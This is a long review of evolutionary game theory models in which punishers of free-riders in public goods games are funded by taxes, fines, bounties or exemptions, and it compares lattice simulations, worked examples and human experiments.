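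A voluntary tax has a much weaker effect in another model. In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015), cooperators can choose to give part of their income to the punishers, and this helps cooperation only marginally. The two models differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that a lone punisher's wage depends on being able to tax defectors.

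### From 0.87 to 0.88

Doubling the fine from 0.1 to 0.2 brings cooperators back. Punishers and cooperators now coexist over a range of costs that ends abruptly between 0.87 and 0.88. Punishers and cooperators take over the lattice at a cost of 0.87, but at 0.88 a mixture of punishers and defectors takes over instead.

The second mixture occurs over such a narrow range of costs that Lee and colleagues expected readers to suspect an error. Near the edge, runs with identical settings could end differently when they started from random arrangements. They therefore tested the two outcomes against each other on a 400 by 400 lattice, filling one half with punishers and cooperators and the other half with defectors. For the first 20,000 steps, they let no player copy across the border. They opened it after the punishers and cooperators had settled into a stable mixture with slightly more cooperators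 than punishers.

At 0.87 the mixture of punishers and cooperators spread until it filled the lattice. At 0.88 the defectors advanced and the cooperators died out, but some punishers survived among the defectors. The defectors ended with a much larger share than the cooperators had held before the border opened.

When the punisher costs 0.87, slightly more than half the population contributes and the average player earns roughly 0.6 per game. Just above that cost, nobody contributes and the average falls below zero. With the same tax and fine, the well-mixed model has a similar drop at a cost of about 0.79, so playing with neighbours lets cooperation survive a slightly more expensive punisher.

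### The best cost lies near the edge

On the lattice too, the average payoff peaks at an intermediate punishment cost, with or without the tax. Raising the cost turns some punishers into contributors, as in the well-mixed model, until it is high enough for defectors to return.

Where cooperators coexist only with punishers, their share grows as the punishment cost rises, so the average payoff is highest toward the upper end of that range. With the tax and fine both at 0.2, raising the cost by 0.01 at the upper end wipes out all cooperation. A planner who set the cost to maximise the average payoff would therefore leave almost no room for estimation error.

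### When the lattice is too small

If the spirals are about as wide as the lattice, the shares of the three strategies swing, and a large enough swing can eliminate one strategy by chance. The other two then compete without the third, which used to beat one of them and lose to the other.

If cooperators die out first on a small lattice, punishers then defeat the defectors, so a simulation can end with only punishers even though a higher cost has made punishing less attractive. If defectors die out first, cooperators should displace the punishers and everyone should contribute. Neither result would reflect the long-run outcome on a large lattice. Lee and colleagues found that the swings grow as the cost approaches the point where the cycle breaks, so simulations need larger and larger lattices near that boundary, where its exact position is of most interest.

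A random start can mislead even on a fairly large lattice. Perc and colleagues describe a simulation of pool punishment on a lattice with 390 players on a side. When the strategies started out scattered at random, only pool punishers survived. With the same settings but a prepared start, all three strategies survived, which was the correct long-run state. Random scattering gives each strategy the same amount of space, but a mixture of strategies that forms slowly may lose one of them before the mixture can compete. Perc and colleagues also consider random starts unnatural for studying people, since social movements usually begin with a local group of like-minded members.

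*Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (2016) rejects the objection that outcomes which need hundreds of thousands of players have little to do with villages. It argues that the large lattice is necessary at first so that every possible mixture has a chance to form and the contest between them is fair.

That is a good reply if the aim is to find out which mixture wins once it exists. It is less convincing as a forecast for a fishing village of 200 people, where a cycle might never start or might soon end by chance. For a community of that size, the supposedly false results from small lattices could be more realistic. The mixture of cooperators and punishers is a safer guide than the cycle because it doesn't depend on large spirals.

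### When is the tax worth having?

Lee and colleagues advise communities to estimate the cost of punishment carefully and to allow a tax only if that cost is "really significant". Even then, they would require punishers to impose a fine large enough to deter defectors. If monitoring the group costs little, access to the common pool is enough to compensate punishers, and a tax only attracts more of them.

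The first half of this advice follows from their comparison of the two taxes. The second half needs care, because heavier fines don't help in every lattice model. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) studied two kinds of punisher separately. Larger fines increased cooperation when the punishers also contributed. When the punishers were defectors, cooperation did not rise steadily with the fine, and an outcome that had disappeared at one level of fine returned at a higher one. Lee and colleagues' punishers don't contribute either, although nobody fines them for it.

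### Do people behave like players on a lattice?

The claim that unpaid punishers can manage on their own depends on blocks of punishers advancing against defectors, which happens when people copy neighbours who earn more. The evidence on whether people do this is mixed.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the imitation rule with 144 participants on four-by-four lattices. Participants played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game, with each of their four neighbours. Some could see their neighbours' earnings and choices, while others saw only the choices. Those who saw the earnings were more likely to switch to the behaviour of a neighbour who had earned more, and the effect grew with the gap in earnings. This partly supports the imitation rule. But cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within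 roughly ten rounds in both groups, so copying did not prevent the decline.

Other work finds that people pay little attention to their neighbours' earnings. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated players who followed the decision rules that experimenters had observed in people on lattices. The lattice gave cooperation no advantage, and a calculation that ignored the lattice predicted the average level of cooperation very well. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared many ways of updating strategies and found the same for every one that ignores neighbours' payoffs.

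*Freedom of choice adds value to public goods* (Shi, Romić and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest human counterpart to Lee and colleagues' game. The study recruited 596 students in Kunming, China, and placed some of them on a seven-by-seven lattice, where each played in five overlapping groups of five, with a synergy factor of 4 and no punishment. When players had to give equally to all five pools or give nothing, about half contributed. Two other networks, with randomly drawn links, produced similar levels. When players could decide how to divide their contributions among the pools, more than 80% contributed from the first round, on every network. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) likewise found that the shape of a network of 24 people had no significant effect on average contributions.

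Fixed neighbours can raise cooperation in some conditions. *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues) reports an experiment with 225 people. Median cooperation was 4% among players whose partners changed every round and 38% among those with two permanent neighbours. A third group had permanent neighbours and could also pay 1 to make them lose 4. Cooperation in that group was 37%, no better than without punishment, and the median payoff per round was 0.58 instead of 1.52. Punishers and fixed neighbours reinforce each other on the lattice, but they did not in this experiment, where players punished at their own expense and nobody specialised in punishing.

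This uncertainty affects the argument for a tax. If people imitate successful neighbours, small communities with cheap monitoring may need no tax, as Lee and colleagues say. If networks make little difference to behaviour, the well-mixed model is the better guide, and in that model unpaid punishers never sustain cooperation. The case for paying them would then be stronger than the lattice results suggest.

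The fixed tax is a further limitation. Lee and colleagues tried only two values, so a tax between 0 and 0.2 might still keep defectors out without filling the lattice with punishers. No one in the model can adjust the tax, refuse to hire another punisher or dismiss one. The large region in which punishers crowd out everyone else depends on this open recruitment, and a community that stopped hiring after two punishers would avoid that outcome.

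## Does the tax remove second-order free-riding or move it?

Lee and colleagues assume that punishers can collect the tax from everyone, so nobody in the tax-funded model can free-ride on the funding of punishment by refusing to pay.

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) makes a similar assumption. It models an institution that players pay for in advance, and it leaves out anyone who refuses to take part, including people who don't recognise the institution's right to punish.

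Second-order free-riding returns in models where people can refuse the tax, because they leave the funding to others. Even when people can't refuse the tax, they may leave the work of punishing to others unless the wage covers its cost.

### If some people don't pay

The worked example for a well-mixed population shows how much depends on collection. It uses groups of five, a synergy factor of 3, and a tax and a fine of 0.2 each.

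If anyone can refuse the tax without penalty, a cooperator who refuses keeps an extra 0.2 per game and loses nothing, so refusers displace payers. Eventually only punishers pay into the fund, which returns their own money to them. The result is the same as in the untaxed model, where everyone ends up defecting if punishing costs more than 0.4.

If punishers can tax everyone except defectors, revenue is unaffected once defectors have gone, but the tax no longer cancels out of the choice between contributing and defecting. A defector now saves 0.6, which is 0.4 from not contributing plus 0.2 in tax. To deter defection, punishers must make up three quarters of the population instead of half.

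As a result, cooperators and punishers can keep defectors out only if punishing costs between 0.60 and 0.67. With a universal tax, the upper limit was 0.79. Within the narrower range, the average player earns no more than 0, which is what a population of untaxed defectors earns. Punishers also can no longer invade a population of defectors, because a lone punisher there has nobody else to tax.

Fines for evasion could restore payment. At a punishment cost of 0.70, punishers make up about two thirds of the population, so a player meets 2.7 of them on average. If each one fined evaders 0.2, a cooperator who skipped the tax would save 0.2 but lose up to 0.53 in fines. The fines would still deter evasion if each punisher noticed at least 38% of evaders.

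### Punishers who also contribute

A tax that everyone pays doesn't determine who will punish. In Lee and colleagues' model, a player who becomes a punisher automatically stops contributing. *Replicator dynamics of public goods game with tax-based punishment* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2022) separates the choice to punish from the choice to contribute. Besides cooperators and defectors who don't punish, its model has punishers who contribute and punishers who defect. Everyone pays the same tax, and all punishers share the revenue. Punishers fine anyone who doesn't contribute, including other punishers.

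A cooperator can contribute and pay the tax but still leave the punishing to someone else. In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, Li, Kang and colleagues found that when the synergy factor is low in a well-mixed population, defectors coexist with defecting punishers and nobody contributes. Above a critical synergy factor, cooperators and contributing punishers replace them.

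The payoffs explain this pattern. Punishing brings the same wage and the same cost whether or not the punisher contributes. The punishers' share of the population, z, therefore settles where the wage equals the cost, regardless of what happens to the common pool. With a contribution of 1, contributing then pays if

r > N[1 − β(N − 1)z]

With a tax of 0.2 and a punishment cost of 0.7, about 18% of the population punish. If the fine is 0.2, contributing earns more than free-riding only when r is above 4.3, so at r = 3 nobody contributes. Raising the fine to 0.6 lowers this threshold to about 2.85, so at r = 3 everyone contributes and earns 1.8 on average.

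When punishers don't have to contribute, the average is only 0.21 at the same tax, cost and fine. Two thirds of the population become punishers, because they get an exemption worth 0.4 as well as a wage. The exemption, not the tax, therefore causes most of the poor performance of tax-paid punishers in the earlier example. Its one advantage is that it attracts enough punishers for a small fine to work.

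Cooperators who don't punish have no advantage over punishers at this balance, because the wage exactly covers the cost of punishing. But the model assumes that everyone who takes the wage punishes.

### The tax has to cover the work

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, who had earlier studied the exempt punishers, put these four strategies on a lattice in *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*. They tried all 14,641 combinations of 11 values each for the tax, the punishment cost, the fine and the synergy factor. The synergy factor ranged from 3 to 5, and the other three from 0 to 1.

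Much of the results follows from how many punishers a group's tax can support. If k members of a group of five punish, each receives 5T/k. Punishing pays better than not punishing when this amount exceeds G_P.

| Tax | Who gains by punishing | Typical outcomes on the lattice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than the punishment cost | Everyone, even if all five punish | Contributing punishers only |
| Between a fifth of the cost and the full cost | Punishers in groups with few others | Cooperators with contributing punishers, or defectors with defecting punishers if the fine and synergy factor are low |
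| A fifth of the cost or less | Nobody | Defectors, joined by cooperators if the synergy factor is high |

When the tax exceeds the punishment cost, contributing punishers usually take over the whole lattice, almost regardless of the synergy factor r. In a group where everyone punishes, a member who stops contributing receives four fines. At r = 3 that member saves only 0.4, so contributing is worthwhile if each fine is above 0.1. At higher r, a smaller fine is enough.

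In Lee and colleagues' earlier model, a generous tax also filled the lattice with punishers, but nobody contributed and each punisher lost G_P per game. Here, a population of only punishers still wastes money on monitoring one another, but it produces something, so at r = 3 each punisher earns 2 − G_P.

If the tax is smaller than the cost, the fine matters more. At a cost of 1, a tax of 0.3 and a synergy factor of 3.6, a small fine leaves defectors and defecting punishers dominant. With a somewhat larger fine, defecting punishers fine each other so heavily that they die out, leaving only defectors. At a fine of 0.27, the population changes abruptly, and cooperators, defectors and contributing punishers coexist. With still larger fines, the defectors gradually disappear. Once they are gone, the size of the fine makes no difference.

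With the tax cut to 0.2, a lone punisher in a group now collects 1, which only just covers the cost of punishing, and two punishers collect 0.5 each. Cooperators therefore do better than contributing punishers, even though both pay the tax. This is still second-order free-riding, but people are avoiding the work of punishing rather than the expense of funding it.

With a fine of 0.9, this free-riding becomes part of a three-way cycle like the one in Lee and colleagues' untaxed model, except that the punishers now contribute. Cooperators decline and disappear as the synergy factor falls from a high value, but they return when it falls further. A less productive pool strengthens defectors against cooperators, which benefits the contributing punishers, who beat defectors. This keeps the cycle going, so cooperators survive.

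Yang and Yang also found that altruistic punishers in their model maintain cooperation better when they receive tax money. But the lattice results show that a tax everyone pays may still be too small to make anyone want to punish.

### When contributors can decline

In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox compared a compulsory tax with an optional one. They simulated 20 subpopulations of ten players each, with a synergy factor of 3. Players mostly copied others in their own subpopulation, but for every 20 comparisons within subpopulations, there were on average ten between players drawn from the whole population. Players sometimes switched strategy at random.

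In this model, punishers contribute to the pool, and each pays 0.5 per defector in the group to take 1.6 from that defector. In one version, the other contributors pay a tax that the punishers share. Defectors don't pay the tax, so it isn't uniform, and revenue falls as defectors replace those contributors, even though punishing becomes more expensive. A lone punisher among nine defectors spends 4.5 and collects no tax.

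The main simulations used a tax of about 0.025, which Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox chose so that taxpayers and punishers would balance at equal numbers. Requiring every contributor who didn't punish to pay it raised cooperation slightly compared with no tax. The gain was smaller in the linked subpopulations than in a single well-mixed one. At much higher rates, defectors became rare, punishers became common and taxpayers shrank to a small minority, but the pool survived because the punishers contributed.

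Making the tax optional adds cooperators who contribute to the pool but don't pay the punishers. They earn more than taxpayers in the same group by exactly the amount of the tax. Cooperation was lower than with no tax at all, unless the tax was very high. At very high rates, the few remaining taxpayers paid heavily to support the punishers. Random switching probably kept this going by replacing taxpayers who gave up.

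An optional tax does worse than none, which is strange because people who ignore it are playing the original game. Part of the reason may be how the model handles random switching. A defector who switches at random becomes a punisher half the time when there are three strategies, but only a third of the time when taxpayers are added as a fourth. Some of the loss could therefore come from fewer new punishers rather than from free-riding on the tax.

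Other work suggests free-riding is still a serious problem for voluntary funding. In the lattice model of *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), the institution cannot sustain itself if even a tiny fraction of cooperators don't fund it. The paper concludes that these cooperators are a greater obstacle than defectors.

### A few volunteers may be enough

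Voluntary funding can work better if people know whether an institution exists before they decide whether to contribute. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) models groups of five in which one payer is enough to establish an institution that fines everyone who doesn't contribute. Funding the institution costs a payer 0.7, and the synergy factor is 3. As in Sigmund and colleagues' game, each contribution goes only to the other members of the group.

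Players can be "opportunists" only because the institution is visible. Opportunists never pay for the institution, and they contribute to the pool only if someone else has paid for the institution. They are second-order free-riders, but the threat of a fine gets them to contribute.

In a population of payers and opportunists, a payer always earns 1.3, because paying guarantees that the whole group contributes. An opportunist earns 2 if another member pays and 0 if nobody does. The two strategies earn the same when the chance that another member pays is 65%, which happens when about 77% of the population are opportunists.

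Only 23% of players pay, but about 73% of groups have at least one payer and contribute fully. In the other 27%, nobody contributes. The average payoff is 1.3, the same as if everyone paid. Players still free-ride on the institution, but this doesn't end cooperation, because free-riders lose as much from being in groups without a payer as they save by not paying.

Schoenmakers and colleagues also tried to reduce non-payment. Splitting a fixed bill among the payers, so that each pays less when others join in, didn't eliminate it, but fining non-payers did. Pool punishment also depends on such fines in Sigmund and colleagues' model, and *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* tests this prediction with people.

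This result offers some hope for communities that can't enforce a tax, but it depends on enforcement being cheap. One payer can protect a group of five for 0.7, and further payers don't strengthen the deterrent. If a guard's wage were more than one person could afford, a group would need several volunteers at once.

### Inspectors who take bribes

A compulsory tax needs someone to catch evaders, and evaders may try to bribe that person. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) models this with two 50-by-50 lattices, one for citizens and one for officials. Each official supervises the group of five centred on the citizen in the same position. Players copy more successful players on their own lattice.

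The tax in this model is the contribution to the common pool itself. Taxpayers contribute 1 and evaders contribute nothing. Honest officials charge evaders a fine of between 1 and 2, while corrupt officials let them off in return for a bribe, set at a fixed fraction of the fine. All officials receive a fee for each taxpayer in their group. Corrupt officials also pay a cost to hide what they do.

Because the fine is always larger than the contribution, evasion can be profitable only in groups whose official takes bribes. In one set of simulations, each evader adds 0.3 to a corrupt official's income and hiding corruption costs 0.1, so a single evader makes corruption profitable. An official who supervises five taxpayers and no evaders does better by staying honest. Honest officials and taxpayers therefore tend to occupy the same parts of the two lattices, and each helps the other survive.

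Larger fines made compliance easier to sustain. With a fine of 1.1, taxpayers could survive only if the synergy factor was above about 2.37. With a fine of 1.6, they appeared when the synergy factor was 1.75, and once it reached 2, everyone paid and every official was honest.

At a fine of 1.2, compliance was hardest to achieve when the bribe was about 45% of the fine. Taxpayers and honest officials did well when the bribe was below 6% of the fine, because it was too small to make corruption worthwhile, and when it was above 75%, because evaders were better off paying the tax.

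An expensive bribe can support some compliance when every official is corrupt. At a synergy factor of 2, and when hiding corruption costs almost nothing, nobody paid the tax if the bribe was 0.42, but about half the citizens did if it was 0.48. A bribe of 0.48 cuts the extra cost of paying the tax from 1 to 0.52. This has roughly the same effect as raising the synergy factor to 3.85, just above the 3.74 that cooperators need on a lattice without punishment. A bribe of 0.42 is equivalent to a factor of only about 3.45.

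Paying officials more also helped slightly. When the fee rose from 0.05 to 0.2, taxpayers appeared at a synergy factor of 2.18 instead of 2.3. The effect is small because honest and corrupt officials in the same position get the same fee. Higher fees favour honesty only because honest officials tend to supervise more taxpayers.

These results concern whether people obey officials and don't show whether a tax can pay for those officials. The fees don't come out of the citizens' payoffs, and there is always one official for every citizen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the equal numbers are unrealistic.

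### Who audits the officials?

*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models both the wages and the temptation to evade paying them. Players play a donation game, in which one player can pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. An institution publicly announces which players have good reputations, and people help only those players. Without the institution, people disagree about each other's reputations, cooperation collapses and everyone earns 0.

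People would therefore accept any tax up to the whole gain the institution makes possible. Kessinger and Plotkin measure the tax rate as a share of that gain. The institution audits people at random and gives the tax evaders it catches a bad reputation. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that evaders who otherwise cooperate can't spread if the chance of an audit is higher than the tax rate. At a tax rate of 20%, catching slightly more than one evader in five each round is enough.

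This punishment costs the population nothing, because people who refuse to help an evader save the cost of helping. It therefore avoids the regress that Henrich and Boyd described. But it works only because players can choose whom to help, and people who contribute to a common pool don't have that choice.

A high tax makes evasion harder to prevent, but a low tax funds smaller salaries, which makes officials cheaper to bribe. An official who loses one round's salary if caught will accept any bribe larger than the salary multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the salary is 100 and the chance is 5%, a bribe of just over 5 is enough.

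Bribing the whole institution costs one person's tax multiplied by the number of taxpayers and by the chance of catching a corrupt official. With 1,000 taxpayers and a 1% chance, the bribe is ten times the tax. With a 0.05% chance, it is half the tax, and no benefit from cooperation is large enough to keep out defectors who bribe their way to a good reputation every round.

Protection against bribery therefore depends on someone auditing the officials, and Kessinger and Plotkin attach no cost to these audits. They also leave the question of how the institution is founded to political science. In a real community, citizens would have to spend time checking the accounts and removing corrupt officials. This kind of civic effort, which Kamei, Putterman and Tyran studied, remains voluntary even where the tax is compulsory.

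## What happens if the punished pay the punishers instead?

A tax brings in the same money whether or not anyone defects. If five players each pay 0.2, their group's punishers have 1 to share. Fines bring in money only while there are defectors. At 0.2 per defector, a punisher collects 0.8 among four defectors but nothing among four cooperators, although watching them costs just as much.

Punishers paid from fines depend on the behaviour they are supposed to stop. If they stop too much of it, they lose their income and have a reason to quit.

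### The same five players, without the tax

The earlier example, with a fine of 0.2 and a punishment cost of 0.70, can show what this does to cooperation. This time nobody pays a tax, and each punisher keeps the fines in full. In Lee and colleagues' formulas, the payoffs of cooperators and defectors lose only the tax. If N_D is the number of defectors among the other members of the group, the punisher's payoff becomes:

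rcN_C/N − G_P + βN_D

This version is an illustration made for this reference, and so are the figures that follow from it.

Suppose a group has three cooperators, one defector and one punisher. Each share of the pool is 1.8, so the cooperators end with 0.8 each and the defector with 1.6. The punisher collects a single fine of 0.2 and ends with 1.3, compared with 1.9 under the tax.

Suppose the defector starts contributing, so that everyone except the punisher now cooperates. Each share rises to 2.4, and the punisher ends with 1.7 after paying the cost of watching. That is 0.3 less than the 2 the punisher would end with by giving up the job and contributing.

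### Round and round

In a well-mixed population, a player who switches from cooperating to punishing saves 0.4 by not contributing but pays 0.7 to keep watch, so the player comes out ahead only if fines bring in more than 0.3. A punisher's expected income from fines is 0.8 times the defectors' share of the population, so punishing earns more than cooperating only if more than 37.5% of players defect. Similar arithmetic gives the other two comparisons.

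| Comparison | When it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Punishing earns more than defecting | Cooperators are below 12.5% of the population |
| Cooperating earns more than punishing | Defectors are below 37.5% |
| Defecting earns more than cooperating | Punishers are below 50% |

Punishers can enter a population of defectors. The first one collects 0.8 in fines from the other four members of its group and pays 0.7, which leaves it 0.1 ahead of defectors in other groups, compared with 0.3 under the tax. In general, punishers can enter if β(N − 1) > G_P, so entry depends on the size of the fine, which it did not under the tax.

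Once punishers make up more than half the population, cooperators earn more than defectors. As defectors become scarce, punishers collect less in fines, and cooperators begin to earn more than punishers too. The punishers' share then falls below half, so defectors again earn more than cooperators and become more common. While most of the population cooperates, the few remaining punishers earn less than the defectors they fine. Punishers recover only after defectors have replaced nearly all the cooperators.

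The population circles a point with 12.5% cooperators, 37.5% defectors and 50% punishers. Over a full cycle the average payoff is −0.10, compared with 0.21 with the tax. Fines only move money from one player to another, so they cancel out of this average, leaving a gain of 2 for each cooperator and a loss of 0.7 for each punisher.

Payoffs can swing widely around the average. A population that starts with almost all defectors later passes through a period when nearly everyone is a punisher and loses about 0.7, and then one when nearly everyone cooperates and earns about 2. In the equations, these swings stay the same size unless collecting a fine wastes part of it, which makes them grow. If an eighth or more of the fine is wasted, the first punisher can't cover the cost of watching, and everyone keeps defecting.

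In a small population, chance would probably end the cycle by eliminating one of the strategies, as it can on a small lattice.

### The tax wins only in a narrow range

The tax does better at a cost of 0.70, but not at every cost. The table compares a tax of 0.2 with the fine-funded arrangement, keeping the fine at 0.2.

| Punishment cost (G_P) | Average mix when fines pay | Average payoff with fines | Average payoff with the tax |
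| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 38% cooperators, 13% defectors, 50% punishers | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.65 | 19% cooperators, 31% defectors, 50% punishers | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| 0.70 | 13% cooperators, 38% defectors, 50% punishers | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 6% cooperators, 44% defectors, 50% punishers | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | Defectors only | 0 | −0.28 |
| 1.10 | Defectors only | 0 | −0.20 |

The tax gives the higher average only when the cost of punishing is between about 0.67 and 0.79. Between 0.4 and about 0.67, fines avoid the excess of punishers that the tax causes, because punishers lose their income when there is nobody to fine. Below 0.4, fines don't help, because the exemption alone lets punishers displace everyone else. Above about 0.79, fine-funded punishers die out, whereas tax-funded punishers survive among defectors.

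What the tax does offer in its favourable range is a steady state without defectors. The fine-funded population never reaches one.

### What would steady the cycle?

Raising the fine from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the average payoff from −0.10 to 0.95, and the population then circles a point with 56% cooperators, 19% defectors and 25% punishers. With the tax of 0.2, the average payoff at this larger fine is still only 0.21. With a lower tax of 0.10, an established population of cooperators and punishers keeps defectors out and earns about 1.28. But this tax raises only 0.5 per group, which isn't enough to bring the first punisher into a population of defectors.

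Lowering the cost of punishment also raises the average payoff, as long as the cost stays above 0.4. Punishers then need less income from fines, so fewer defectors are enough to keep them punishing.

A reserve fund would save fines collected while there are defectors and use them to pay punishers after the defectors have gone. With the original fine and cost, each punisher would then need an extra 0.3 per game. If half the population must remain punishers, the fund has to pay out 0.15 per head in every game with no fines coming in, so it can prolong cooperation but not sustain it permanently. Building the fund is also difficult, since the first punishers among defectors net only 0.1 per game and have little to save.

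Combining fines with a modest tax works better than either the fines alone or the tax of 0.2. If everyone pays a tax of 0.10 and punishers also keep the fines they collect, the swings die away, because each punisher's share of the tax is largest when punishers are few. The population settles at about 37% cooperators, 13% defectors and 50% punishers, with an average payoff of 0.38.

With a tax of 0.16, defectors disappear, leaving 48% cooperators and 52% punishers, who earn about 0.59. The same tax without the fines can also support this mixture, but a population reaches it only from some starting points. Letting punishers keep the fines removes that dependence, because they earn most from fines when defectors are common. Once the defectors are gone and there is no one left to fine, the tax pays the punishers.

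### A standing cost, or a cost per offence?

In the illustration, a punisher pays 0.70 even when there is nobody to punish. Li and colleagues compared this kind of standing cost with a cost paid only for each defector punished, in their model of egoistic punishment. Their punishers contribute to the pool, and each one takes back from every defector up to r/5, the amount the defector gained from that punisher's contribution.

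In their lattice simulations at r = 2, a punisher recovered 0.4 from each defector, and punishing cost 0.5. When punishers paid this cost once per game, however many defectors there were, all three strategies survived in a rock-paper-scissors cycle like the one in the untaxed lattice model. When they paid it for each defector, defectors first wiped out the cooperators, and then punishers wiped out the defectors, leaving only punishers, all of whom contributed.

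This is surprising because punishers in the second case lost 0.1 on every defector they fined, while those in the first case made a profit whenever a group had two or more defectors. The losses mattered less than the standing cost because they stopped once no defectors were left, and a punisher then earned exactly as much as a cooperator.

With a standing cost, a punisher who contributes can match a cooperator's earnings only if fines cover the whole cost, so some defectors must remain to pay them. Li and colleagues found that at r = 2 and a cost of 0.1, raising the fine hardly changed the total share of contributors, but fewer of them were punishers and more were cooperators who left the punishing to others.

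At r = 3.5 and a high fine, punishers could also eliminate the defectors and then lose to the cooperators, leaving only cooperators. This happened over a range of low costs. At that r, cooperators on a lattice can't survive against defectors without punishers, so this state should collapse if enough defectors return. At somewhat higher costs, cooperators eliminated the punishers while defectors were still present, and the defectors took over. All three strategies coexisted only at still higher costs.

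Li and colleagues also compared their punishers with altruistic ones, who keep nothing. When punishers paid a standing cost, those who recovered money from defectors could sustain cooperation with smaller fines and higher costs than altruistic punishers could.

### Why bounties nearly eliminate defection

*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* reports the most favourable results for self-financing punishment. Besides the taxes described earlier, Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox tested bounties, which they modelled by lowering the cost of punishing a defector until it became negative. In one of their examples, some social insect workers enforce the rules by eating eggs that other workers have laid illicitly, and gain protein by doing so.

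With the model's standard fine and cost, a punisher who could keep the whole fine would make 1.1 on each offence. In simulations across a range of costs, defectors dominated when the cost of punishing was high. As the cost fell, punishers spread, followed by cooperators. When each punishment brought a profit, punishers did better than both other strategies, and defection became rare.

There is no cycle here, although these punishers also get part of their income from offences. They contribute to the pool and pay nothing when there is nobody to punish, so they don't fall behind cooperators when defectors become scarce. They even stay slightly ahead, because Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox assume that players make mistakes. A cooperator or punisher acts like a defector about once in a hundred games, so punishers collect a few bounties even when everyone intends to cooperate. Random switching between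 strategies also adds some real defectors.

Mistakes at that rate wouldn't bring in enough fines to support the punishers in the illustration. If 1% of the other players defected by accident, a punisher would collect less than 0.01 per game but would need 0.3. The bounty model therefore suits a community whose members punish offences they happen to notice while doing their own work. It is a poor guide to whether fines can support a full-time guard.

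The punished can also pay the group instead of the punisher. Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox tested "monitors", who fine defectors and also force them to contribute to the pool. This reduced defection very slightly in a single well-mixed population at moderate punishment costs, but slightly increased it in 20 linked subpopulations. One possible reason for the increase is that the forced contributions enrich everyone in the group, including its defectors, who then spread more easily to other groups.

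### A bigger reward can help the bystanders

Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, studied rewards for catching criminals in a game with three kinds of player on a lattice. Criminals gain by victimising ordinary people, who neither commit crimes nor punish them. Punishers fine criminals and receive a reward for each one they meet. They also lose 0.5 in every encounter, even with law-abiding players, so they bear a standing cost like the punishers in the illustration.

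With a small reward, only criminals survived. With a larger one, punishers survived alongside them. When the reward rose further, ordinary people also appeared, and their share grew with the reward even though they received none of it. Ordinary people do better than punishers because they avoid the cost of punishing, so anything that helps punishers spread gives ordinary people more punishers to displace. Ordinary people are then easy targets for criminals, and crime never disappeared.

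Perc and Szolnoki also let punishers choose how much effort to make. Some paid a third or two thirds of the full cost, and imposed and received proportionally less. These partial-effort punishers competed better with ordinary people. But compared with having only full-effort punishers, crime fell only when there was little to gain from it, and rose over a wide range of higher temptations.

The reward in this model is also independent of the fine. In the simulations with different levels of effort, the full reward was 1.5 and the full fine was 1, so the criminals' fines couldn't have covered the whole reward. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as a tax, but nobody in the model pays it.

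### Cheats who punish cheats

Punishers can also support themselves by free-riding, as the untaxed punishers on the lattice do. In the simulation in *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007), altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, so punishers tended to be selfish. The paper challenged the usual assumption that punishers are "solid citizens" who don't cheat.

Eldakar explains in Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* that a lone cheat in a group of altruists does very well, and that the best way to protect that position is to stop others from cheating. In the article's example, some workers in a tree wasp colony lay eggs themselves but sting other workers that try to do the same.

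Peter Richerson, who studies the evolution of cooperation, says in the article that "allowing the punishers to defect in effect does compensate them" for their work. In the five-player game, a punisher saves 0.4 by not contributing. Unlike income from fines, this saving remains when no one else defects. Because a selfish punisher needs others to cooperate, it has a stronger interest in deterring defectors than a punisher paid from fines.

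The weakness is that nothing limits how many selfish punishers there are or how much they take. Richerson warns that people who start by enforcing contracts can end up running a protection racket. Wilson accepts that the resulting mix of cheats and cooperators may not be good for the group, and suggests that competition between groups would have to keep the cheats in check.

In Eldakar and Wilson's later simulation, selfish punishers became less common when punishing cost little, because many others then also punished. In Lee and colleagues' model, by contrast, exempt punishers took over the lattice when costs were low. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues' cooperators can't punish, however little it costs.

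### The economists' case for letting enforcers keep the fine

Economists had debated fine-funded enforcement long before these models appeared. Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed a radical version in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. According to Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private firms and individuals would investigate offences, catch the offenders and prosecute them. They would keep the whole fine if they succeeded and pay the defendant's legal expenses if they failed.

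One argument for paying punishers from fines is that it discourages bribery. An offender who faces a fine of 100 will pay almost that much to avoid it. An official on a fixed salary gains nothing from collecting the fine, so even a small bribe may be tempting. An enforcer who keeps the fine would lose money by accepting a bribe of less than 100, and the offender has no reason to offer more than the fine.

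Another advantage is that only offenders have to fund the enforcer. Landes and Posner point out that if people hire guards, their neighbours benefit from the lower crime rate without paying. This is an everyday example of second-order free-riding, which doesn't arise when the enforcer's income comes from offenders.

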